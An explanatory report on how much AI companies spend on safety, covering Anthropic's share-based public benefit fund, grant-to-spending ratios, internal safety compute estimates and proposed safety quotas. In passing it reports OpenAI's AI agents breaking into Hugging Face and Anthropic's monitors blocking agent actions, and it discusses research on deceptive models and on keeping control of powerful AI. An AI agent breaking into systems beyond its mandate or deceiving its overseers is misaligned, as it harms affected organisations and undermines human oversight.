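The fund starts with 5% of the company's shares. According to Anthropic's announcement, the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, though Rao described the condition as unspecified revenue targets. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, for example, the board could first add shares when the company reached $2.25 trillion. If it added the 2%, the fund would hold 7% of the company, worth $157.5 billion, more than double its initial $75 billion.

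The board doesn't have to add anything, so only the first 5% is firm. Anthropic has already transferred those shares, so its stockholders presumably approved.

The fund is a limited liability company, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) called it "a new entity within the company". Anthropic said it preferred this form to a charity because it wanted to move easily between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

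An LLC of this kind is not a private foundation, so the 5% minimum payout doesn't apply to the fund, and Anthropic could leave all the shares where they are for twenty years. The fund also doesn't have to publish the tax return that a charity would. Willison (2026) made the same point about Anthropic itself. Unlike OpenAI's non-profit, Anthropic doesn't file yearly public documents with the tax authority, because it is a public benefit corporation and not a non-profit. Since its listing, Anthropic has had to publish accounts for investors, which may show what the fund spends if the sums are large enough to matter to shareholders. But the accounts don't have to list each recipient, as a charity's return must for larger grants.

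A company that places its own shares in a subsidiary it fully owns hasn't yet given anything away. The group's consolidated accounts don't count these shares as outstanding, and the other shareholders' portion of the company shrinks only when the subsidiary sells or donates some of them. If the subsidiary is an LLC, the company can usually rewrite its rules as the sole owner, so a later board could slow or redirect the giving unless the subsidiary's terms prevent it. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate charity that owns its shares, and the company can't take them back.

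Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Unless it appoints someone else, decisions about the fund rest with whoever controls the company. Two groups share that control, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a company of their own.

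The trust could in principle protect the fund from commercial pressure. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The listing adds pressure from new shareholders, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the demand for profits as a test of the company's public promises. Shareholders who dislike dilution would have a reason to want the fund to sell its shares slowly.

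Anthropic has earmarked none of the fund for safety research. The one example it works through is the effect of AI on jobs, and its commercial reason for keeping safety research in-house would also apply to much of what outside safety groups do. The fund could still support such groups, but for now a total of corporate money for AI safety research should include none of the $70 billion.

### Employees and early investors

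Much more Anthropic stock may reach charity through the company's co-founders and employees. Besides the co-founders' pledges, about half of all employees take part in a donation-matching scheme, Olson reports. The company matched early employees' donations three to one, so an employee who gave 1,000 shares would have sent 4,000 to charity. Together with the new fund, these pledges cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to a company estimate reported by EconoTimes. That is about $300 billion at the listing valuation, and the fund accounts for a quarter of it.

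This money is more likely than the fund's to pay for independent safety research, because the donors choose the recipients and many of them care about the subject. Olson notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a major danger. Still, the donors may prefer global health or animal welfare.

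Some of Anthropic's early investors already fund safety research. Jaan Tallinn, one of the philanthropic donors to the AI Safety Fund, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt also took part, as did Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune supports the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Their grants count as independent philanthropy, but any of them who kept the shares has gained enormously from the company's growth.

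*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That would equal the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The projection covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 1% went to AI safety, the field would gain $400 million a year, more than ten times the combined cash of the company grant programmes.

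The listings matter because employees of a private company can hold valuable shares but have little money to give. Anthropic's part of the condition was met in November 2026, but employees and early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell freely. A fall in the share price during that time would reduce the amount they could donate.

### A funder with a stake in growth

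The best argument for paying for safety research with shares is that the budget grows with the industry. If AI companies grew tenfold, a foundation with $100 million in the bank would face ten times as many products, users and possible accidents with the same money. If it had held shares instead, it would have $1 billion. Shares therefore insure against AI becoming much more powerful than people expected.

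But the same shares lose value when the company does badly, and some of the most useful safety work hurts the company. If a grantee found a flaw serious enough to delay a major model, and Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, the Public Benefit Fund would lose about $7 billion on paper. The OpenAI Foundation would be in a similar position if a new law slowed the release of OpenAI's models, even if its directors thought the law was good. Such interests give a funder a reason to choose research subjects that are unlikely to hurt the company, whether or not they also change what researchers find.

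Stan has the same worry about philanthropy that no company controls. Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Stan argues that if the next wave of such grants comes from AI shares, outside scrutiny of the companies will depend on how highly investors value them. An AI disaster that sharply lowered share prices would then reduce the money for safety research when governments and the public most wanted it.

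The usual proposal is for a foundation to sell its AI shares gradually and buy a mix of other assets, so that its budget no longer depends on one company. This works, but slowly. A foundation that sold a tenth of its remaining stake each year would take almost seven years to sell half of it. Broad stock-market funds also hold a lot of AI stock, so a foundation that bought them would still depend partly on AI companies. Selling also gives up part of the growth that was the reason for holding the shares.

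This trade-off is mild for safety grants because they are small relative to the foundations' shareholdings. A programme of $100 million a year for ten years would cost $1 billion, less than 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's holding. The foundation could sell $1 billion of shares now, hold the proceeds in cash, and keep more than 99% of its exposure to AI's growth. Grantees could then publish bad news about OpenAI without shrinking the fund that pays them.

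Cash alone wouldn't help if the people awarding it were worried about the value of the foundation's remaining shares. Defenders of these arrangements therefore also point to separate boards, whose members owe their loyalty to the charitable purpose, not the company's investors. The OpenAI Foundation has such a board, and in September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. That should improve its judgement of safety proposals. Yet the board also controls the company, so its members are responsible for the business as well as the grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the governance structure has alarmed non-profit leaders and watchdogs more than anything else about the foundation. More than 60 organisations have joined a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to press for the charity's assets to serve the public.

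A better safeguard would be a grant committee whose members have no role or shares in the company, with a fixed sum to spend and the right to publish its decisions. The Alignment Project comes close, since a government institute chose the winners and OpenAI only added money. Coefficient Giving is separate from the companies, though it may not be independent of their share prices. Anthropic's fund belongs to the company and holds its shares, and it has neither a published committee nor a fixed sum.

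## Measuring a fund against the company behind it

To judge whether a company gives a lot or a little, one can compare its gifts with its own spending. The calculation is a single division:

relative size = amount the company pays per year ÷ amount the company spends per year

The hard part is choosing the two numbers. People who use only accurate figures can still get answers that differ more than tenfold.

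### Choosing the two numbers

The top number in the ratio should be money the company has paid, or at least approved for named recipients, in one year. Anthropic's public benefit fund adds nothing to that number for now, because the pledged shares are a one-off transfer and none of them has reached a safety researcher. The shares are worth about $70 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $70 billion a year at that rate. Counting the shares would therefore give a ratio of about 100%, as if Anthropic gave away as much as it spent each year.

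A multi-year grant should be spread over its full term before it is compared with a company's annual spending. A $10 million grant over three years comes to about $3.3 million a year. Dividing the full grant by one year's spending still gives a useful upper limit, because if that share is tiny, the actual yearly share is even smaller.

Credits should be listed separately from cash because their value depends on whether they are counted at list price or at what they cost the company to provide. OpenAI's $1 billion of credits for cyberdefence isn't research funding, but it shows the difference. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts OpenAI's spending on compute at $50 billion for 2026. The credits would equal 2% of that at list price, or 0.4% if running the models costs OpenAI a fifth of the list price.

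The denominator is a separate problem, because some of these companies do much more than AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also develops phones and maps, and Microsoft develops office software and games. Their research and development expense covers all of it, so a grant for AI safety looks smaller next to that total than it would next to AI spending alone, for which the companies don't publish a clean figure. Anthropic and OpenAI do little besides AI, so their total spending is a fairer comparison.

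Research and development expense is the closest match for a research grant, since both pay for people and experiments. Capital expenditure is a looser match, because many of the chips it pays for will serve customers, not researchers. It still matters for a company that owns its data centres, because its researchers use those chips too. Adding the two figures would count some chip costs twice, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its working life, and part of this year's capital expenditure is recorded as research expense in later years.

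Adding up different companies' spending causes a similar problem. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on accounts made public by the press, and notes that nearly half went to Microsoft. Microsoft builds data centres partly to supply OpenAI, so a total that included both OpenAI's costs and Microsoft's capital expenditure would count some computers twice.

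Long-term contracts are the worst denominator for this comparison because they run for up to two decades. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took a range of $542 billion to $567 billion from the company's first public filing in October. At about the same time, Tully counted $630 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the first amendment, a week later, gave a total of $895.4 billion, which the October version had left blank. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that the total was by then $900 billion, with about $70 billion due in the next 12 months. A gift of $10 million is about 0.001% of the full total but 0.014% of the amount due within the year, and only the second figure compares like with like.

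### The AI Safety Fund, worked through

When the AI Safety Fund launched in 2023, the technology news site Gizmodo called its $10 million "paltry" and compared it with the $4 billion Amazon had recently put into Anthropic. That comparison is slightly unfair because Amazon was buying a stake in a company and a donor gets no such asset, so research spending is a better test.

Alphabet's annual report for 2023 shows research and development expense of $45.4 billion. Microsoft's shows $27.2 billion for its financial year, which ended that June. Together they spent $72.6 billion. Suppose Google and Microsoft had supplied the fund's whole $10 million and paid it in one year:

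$10 million ÷ $72.6 billion = 0.014%

That is $14 for every $100,000 of research and development. The two companies spent $10 million on research and development about every 72 minutes. Using Microsoft's next financial year, when its research expense rose to $29.5 billion, would lower the result to 0.013%.

Both assumptions overstate the companies' effort. The fund's grants run from 2024 to about the end of 2026, so three years is a more realistic period. That works out to $3.3 million a year, or 0.0046% of the two companies' research expense.

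Google and Microsoft were two of the fund's eight donors. If all eight had given the same amount, the two companies would have contributed $2.5 million together, or about $830,000 a year, which is 0.0011% of their research expense. The actual split is unknown, but their contribution was probably between 0.001% and 0.014% of their research expense. Both percentages would be about a fifth higher if the fund's total was $12 million.

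Capital expenditure gives similar results for 2023. Alphabet spent $32.3 billion and Microsoft $28.1 billion, a total of $60.4 billion. The ceiling is 0.017% of that, or 0.0055% if the money is spread over three years.

No reasonable choice of figures brings these two companies' shares near 0.1%. Anthropic's share would have been larger because the company was so much smaller then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's 2023 spending on compute at $433 million. An equal eighth of the fund, $1.25 million, would have been about 0.3% of that, while the same payment from Microsoft would have been less than 0.005% of its research expense. Anthropic also had other costs, so its true share would have been lower than 0.3% but still far above Microsoft's, a difference that a single ratio for the industry hides.

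### The programmes of 2026

Google DeepMind's multi-agent call offers up to $10 million, the same round sum as the AI Safety Fund in 2023, but Alphabet's spending had grown a lot since then. The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges* reports that Alphabet would double its capital expenditure to about $180 billion. If Google paid for the entire call in one year, the call would equal 0.0056% of that. In 2023, $10 million would have equalled 0.031% of Alphabet's capital expenditure. Google's actual share is probably lower than 0.0056%, because it has partners in the call and some of the grants last two years.

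OpenAI is easier to assess because it published its own contribution of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. This equals 0.022% of its total costs in 2025, or 0.015% of its expected spending on compute in 2026.

The table gives the maximum for each programme, then a lower figure that spreads the money over several years. OpenAI didn't publish a payment schedule, so its rows assume the money is spread over two years.

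| Programme and sum | Company spending per year | Share if paid in one year | Share if spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, $10 million | Alphabet and Microsoft research and development, 2023: $72.6 billion | 0.014% | 0.0046% over three years |
| AI Safety Fund, $10 million | Alphabet and Microsoft capital expenditure, 2023: $60.4 billion | 0.017% | 0.0055% over three years |
| Multi-agent call, $10 million | Alphabet expected capital expenditure: $180 billion | 0.0056% | 0.0028% over two years |
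| OpenAI grant to the Alignment Project, $7.5 million | OpenAI total costs, 2025: $34 billion | 0.022% | 0.011% over two years |
| OpenAI grant to the Alignment Project, $7.5 million | OpenAI expected compute, 2026: $50 billion | 0.015% | 0.0075% over two years |

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the large technology companies' combined capital expenditure on AI at an expected total of nearly $700 billion for 2026, including some spending on leases, power contracts and upkeep. The company grant programmes announced since 2023 total about $37.5 million in cash, including contributions from partners. Even if the large technology companies had paid all of it in 2026, it would equal about 0.005% of that expenditure.

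Anthropic has the most detailed recent accounts, but it has no outside grant programme for safety research with its own published cash sum, so its grants can't be compared with its spending. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI puts the expense at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, or close to $40 billion a year. Giving 0.1% of that would mean about $40 million a year, slightly more than all the company programmes together have announced in three years.

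That expense covers serving customers as well as research. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* has the closest thing to a research figure, an estimate for 2025 drawn from press reports before Anthropic published its accounts. It puts Anthropic's expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. A grant would therefore be more than twice as large a share of training costs as of total expenses.

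Growth on this scale also makes ratios from different years hard to compare. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year. If a company growing like that gave the same amount every year, its giving as a share of compute spending would fall by three-quarters annually. A $10 million gift would have been 2.3% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023 and would be 0.025% of the current yearly rate.

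In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme, about 11% of its operating expenses for the quarter. If a twentieth of that eventually reached AI safety groups, they would get $100 million, far more than any company grant programme has offered them. But nobody has published how much of the money will go to AI safety. Relative to the company's size, Anthropic's safety funding could be almost zero or well above its competitors', depending on how its employees give and whether matched donations count as the company's own.

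### Beside a philanthropist and a government

Percentages also don't show how much research a sum could buy. For that, it helps to compare company grants with what other funders pay.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, an alignment non-profit founded the month before. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. The full grant is more than four times the cash in all the company programmes combined, and the base alone is nearly three times that total.

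The British government has also spent more. In 2023 it gave £100 million, about $125 million at the time, to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. This was start-up money rather than a yearly budget, and it was about 12 times the size of the AI Safety Fund, which followed a few months later. Other funders supplied part of the Alignment Project's £27 million, so that figure isn't the institute's budget either.

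Even these sums are small next to what the companies spend. Anthropic's compute cost almost $110 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the AI Safety Fund's $10 million would last a little over two hours, the British start-up money just over a day, and Resolution's full grant about a day and a half. A tiny ratio doesn't prove that a funder is stingy, since by that test Coefficient Giving and the British government would be stingy too. The ratios are tiny in large part because AI development costs so much.

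### Does a small share mean too little?

The ratio is good evidence of what a company can afford. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. But it also has heavy bills ahead, and Ortutay warns that it will probably run through its cash quickly unless it can raise more. The large technology companies are under some strain too. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But a $10 million grant makes no difference to problems of that size. In May, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic earned roughly $14 million a year in revenue per employee, which is more than the entire grant.

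A company's ability to give more doesn't show that researchers need more. If Alphabet cancelled half its data centres, its grants would double relative to its capital expenditure, but no more researchers would be funded. To say that companies give too little, one needs some idea of which useful research is going undone, what it would cost and who else might pay for it. The ratio also leaves out the safety research a company does itself, for which figures such as the breakdown of computing power in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* are more relevant.

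One defence of small grants is that research is cheap compared with data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, so $10 million would buy about a quarter of a megawatt of capacity. The same money could employ 20 researchers for a year at $500,000 each. Someone working on the mathematics of alignment may need little more than a salary and access to a good model. Even Resolution, with its $160 million, doesn't plan any large training runs.

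This defence works for theory and for many kinds of testing, but it is much weaker for research on how training shapes a model's behaviour. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Less than 10% of that went on final training runs, so more than $4.5 billion went on experiments and other development work. MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research computing, 14 times the AI Safety Fund's $10 million. The companies' researchers evidently find it useful to run many experiments.

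Safety researchers who study training have the same need. Suppose a group wants to know which of five training methods is least likely to produce a deceptive model. It has to train perhaps three models with each method to rule out luck. If each training run costs $2 million, the study costs $30 million before salaries. A $10 million fund can't support it, so the group will study a smaller model and hope that the result also holds for larger ones. Small grants therefore reduce the amount of research and push researchers towards questions that are cheap to answer.

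A more serious defence is that the field can absorb only so much money. Good safety researchers are scarce, new ones take years to train, and a funder that runs out of good proposals will start paying for bad ones. Resolution describes turning extra capital into safety progress as a challenge for non-profits, and part of its own grant depends on successful hiring. Extra money can also go to higher salaries for the same people. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and non-profits normally pay, though it won't match the shares that frontier companies offer.

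Recent grant rounds suggest that the field hasn't reached this limit yet. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI turned down 41 of the applicants it had asked for full proposals. At an average of £450,000 each, their projects would have cost about £18 million, or $25 million. Some were surely not good enough, but OpenAI says the projects its grant added had already passed review, so good projects were waiting for money. Coefficient Giving confirmed $160 million only six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. The AI Safety Fund's second round was much slower, but the cause may have been the process for making grants rather than a lack of researchers.

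The supply of researchers also depends on past funding. A student choosing a subject for a doctorate will look at whether the field has jobs, and a university won't create a post in AI safety for a one-year grant. If companies had funded long fellowships and permanent posts in 2023, more people would now be ready to use the money. A shortage of researchers is a good reason not to multiply a budget a hundredfold in one year, but it doesn't justify keeping the budget flat, because the shortage would then still be there in five years.

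The last defence is that independent work may be worth more per dollar than a company's own. SecureBio's virology test, for example, probably cost the AI Safety Fund only a few hundred thousand dollars. Outside results are also easier to trust, since their authors have no model to sell. A dollar of outside grants therefore shouldn't be treated as equal to a dollar spent inside, but this doesn't justify giving little. If outside research does more good per dollar, a company that cares about safety should fund more of it until the advantage disappears.

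The size of the proposed increase therefore matters. If the large technology companies gave 1% of this year's capital expenditure on AI to outside safety research, the field would receive $7 billion a year, more than 40 times Resolution's grant. It almost certainly couldn't spend that much well next year. If they gave 0.01%, the field would receive $70 million a year. That is nearly twice what all the company programmes have announced since 2023, and it would cover the Alignment Project's 41 unfunded proposals almost three times over. The share would still look tiny beside the companies' accounts, but the case for it rests on unfunded projects that researchers have already designed.

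## Safety spending inside the companies

A company that gives very little money to outsiders may still spend a lot on its own safety work. No frontier AI company appears to report safety spending separately in its accounts, so outsiders have to estimate it from computing power, job titles, publications and experts' grades.

### One week at Anthropic

The closest thing to an official figure is Anthropic's estimate for a single week. It put safety work at about 6% of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12% in the same week.

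The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to its internal data, to monitor such figures.

Gan also quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company describes running its compute as a single pool and planning it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This helps explain why nobody has a better number, since a company that doesn't budget by workload has no ready-made safety budget to publish.

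Other companies disclose even less. In March 2026, Epoch AI wrote that companies rarely reveal how they allocate compute, and that its best source had been documents for stock-market listings. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had just published their research computing costs in such documents. Anthropic has since listed too, but its accounts don't show what it spends on safety. Epoch AI divides AI companies' costs into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety.

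Epoch AI estimates that research took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If research took the same share of the nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and 6% of that went to safety, safety work used about $360 million of compute in the quarter, or $1.4 billion a year. That is almost 40 times the cash in all the company grant programmes since 2023. The estimate is rough because it applies one week's figure to a whole year. The true amount could easily be half or twice as much, but it would still be far larger than the grants.

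The 6% figure may also understate the effort that goes into safety. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Ten researchers who spend a month studying a finished model may use less compute than one failed training run, so safety's share of salaries could be well above its share of compute.

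Much safety work isn't research. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked roughly one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A separate system reviews agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the 50 or so most urgent. A figure for research compute may exclude all of this work.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. A job that used to need 100 units of compute now needs about 120. This doesn't mean that a fifth of OpenAI's compute goes to safety, let alone to safety research.

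OpenAI had also paused some of its frontier training. A pause may be the most expensive safety measure a company takes, but its main cost is delayed or lost revenue, which accountants don't record as safety spending. The same is true of the releases that Anthropic says it has delayed so that its safety measures could keep up.

### Training that makes a model obey also makes it sell

Even a company that disclosed all its accounts would have trouble giving a single figure for its safety spending, because some of the work also improves the product. For example, training a coding assistant not to delete files without permission reduces the risk of an AI agent acting against its user's wishes. That is safety work under almost any definition, but it also makes the assistant much easier to sell.

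A company's safety share can vary several-fold depending on how it counts work that improves both safety and the product. Suppose a company uses 6% of its research compute for work that only improves safety, 20% for work that improves both, and 74% for work that only makes its models more capable. Its safety share is 6% if it counts the mixed work as capability research and 26% if it counts the mixed work as safety research, and it could defend either figure.

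Proposals to slow AI development have to classify work that improves both safety and capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts compute as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean towards a broad definition, because they would rather label some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. A broad definition makes sense for limiting the pace of development, because companies would otherwise rename their projects to avoid the limit. As a measure of safety spending, it would exclude a good deal of work that keeps people safe, including training that makes a coding assistant both safer and more capable.

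A company that reports voluntarily has the opposite incentive, because counting mixed work as safety makes it look more careful. Anthropic probably didn't count much mixed work this way, or its estimate would have been higher than 6%.

### A planeload of people

Counting safety staff is a way to gauge spending without working out what each chip was used for. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March 2026 that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson wrote that investment in their jobs looked "like a rounding error" compared with the money for making AI more powerful.

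A long-haul airliner seats perhaps 250 to 400 people. If the companies employed 300 safety staff, about one planeload, at a cost of $1 million each, they would be spending $300 million a year before any compute. That is eight times the cash in their outside grant programmes, but tiny compared with their spending on capability work.

However, job titles are a poor guide to who does safety work. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model may not have "safety" in their title, and a member of a safety team may spend most of the week making a chatbot more polite. A headcount also gives the same weight to a researcher with thousands of chips and one who can't get any.

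Headcount is also becoming a less reliable measure of how much work gets done. Claude led about 26% of the AI research and development work that Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. A small safety team with hundreds of capable agents may get more done than a large team without them. But if capability teams have the same agents and more compute to run them, safety's share of the work could shrink even if headcounts stay the same.

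### Counting what the companies publish

Publications are easier to collect than staff lists. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. OpenAI's posts went back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, while DeepMind's index began in 2023.

Finke gave each title to a Google language model, which estimated how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of its publications about safety changed over time.

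The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. Much of DeepMind's published work concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone who looked only at recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

That conclusion is stronger than the method can support. The language model classified publications by title alone, and rounding its probabilities loses information. If ten titles each had a 40% chance of being about safety, the method would count none of them, although the best guess would be four. The companies also publish different kinds of work, but the analysis counts a short post on OpenAI's blog and a long technical paper from DeepMind as one publication each. Finke calls this the analysis's biggest fault. The margins of error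 for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

Commenters on the forum version of Finke's analysis found more serious problems. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't searched, so the count for Anthropic was too low. DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its work on language models. All three companies also keep most of their research on improving frontier models secret, which makes safety look like a larger part of their work than it is. These errors bias the results in different directions, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is largest.

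The decline in safety research as a share of Anthropic's publications could be an effect of the company's commercial success. Finke suggests that Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while its product teams began to publish more. The decline is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic cut safety research.

### Grades from a panel

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

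Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The experts gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ there, DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

The index is useful for comparing what companies do, and it can capture changes that a company could make without cutting its safety budget. For example, the panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

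None of the index's 37 indicators measures spending, and only two deal directly with safety research, one covering the company's own technical research and the other its support of outside researchers. Both count towards the existential safety grade, and each expert decides how much weight to give them. If a company closed its own safety laboratory and gave the savings to universities, its grade might not change. The index therefore can't show whether outside grants replace internal work.

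The grading also rewards companies for being open. Five of the nine, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, answered the institute's survey. A company that does careful work in private will get a worse grade than it deserves. However, there is little reason to think any of the three failing companies is hiding a large safety programme, and the report found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

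### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, which later offered the Fast Grants, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company made an unusually specific pledge to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work over four years.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", so the amount would not grow as the company acquired more. If it had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, it owed the team 20,000, which would be only 2% of the total once it had a million chips. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on track.

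The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

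OpenAI didn't publish how much compute the team used, so the evidence comes mostly from people who had left or were unhappy. They had reasons to be critical, but they were also best placed to know, and Leike's public statement fits what Fortune's sources said. The episode shows that an announced share is weak evidence of spending when nobody outside the company can check it. OpenAI's total safety spending may not have fallen when the team ended, because other groups at the company also worked on safety.

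### How large a share should it be?

Many people have proposed targets for safety spending. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This category is broader than safety research because ethical use could include work on fairness or privacy. Even so, a third is more than five times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic estimated went to safety.

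The 2026 proposals are mostly about compute, because auditors can measure it more easily than effort. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a law requiring companies to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research and 70% for serving customers. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could tell them apart. It therefore proposes making companies publish the results of everything they do with the safety compute, and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. It could also meet the requirement by donating the compute to non-profit safety groups instead of using it internally.

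The AI Futures Project admits that a company won't want to use its best code in experiments it has to publish, so researchers may end up studying something less like the real product. The group would therefore start at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise the share once the rules worked.

Larsen and Dean want companies to log every computing job, classify it and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their sample disclosure, which uses made-up figures, research with minimal effect on capabilities rises from 4% of compute to 11%, while capability research falls from 64% to 19%.

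ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would wait until AI systems are considerably more capable than today's and then require 25%. The post takes its figure from nuclear power stations, where safety often makes up 20% to 30% of the capital cost. The comparison is loose, because engineers already know what a containment building has to withstand, while AI safety researchers are still trying to find out what would work.

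| Source | Safety share | Share of what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | Research and development compute | Company's estimate for one week |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date | Pledge over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Recommendation, includes ethical use |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | About 5%, later 25% | All compute | Proposed legal minimum |
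| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | 4%, rising to 11% | All compute | Invented example |
| ptd, November 2026 | 25% | Compute | Proposal for more capable models |

The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. If research takes 60% of Anthropic's compute, 6% of research compute is 3.6% of all compute, which is below even the AI Futures Project's starting level.

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how much a given share would improve safety. A third may be far too much or far too little, depending on how quickly extra research reduces the danger and what people would have to give up for it.

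### Gan's model

Gan models a dangerous period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outdoes top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan assumes that a single company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

At that starting point, safety gets five of 55 units of research compute, or 9%, compared with 6% in Anthropic's own estimate.

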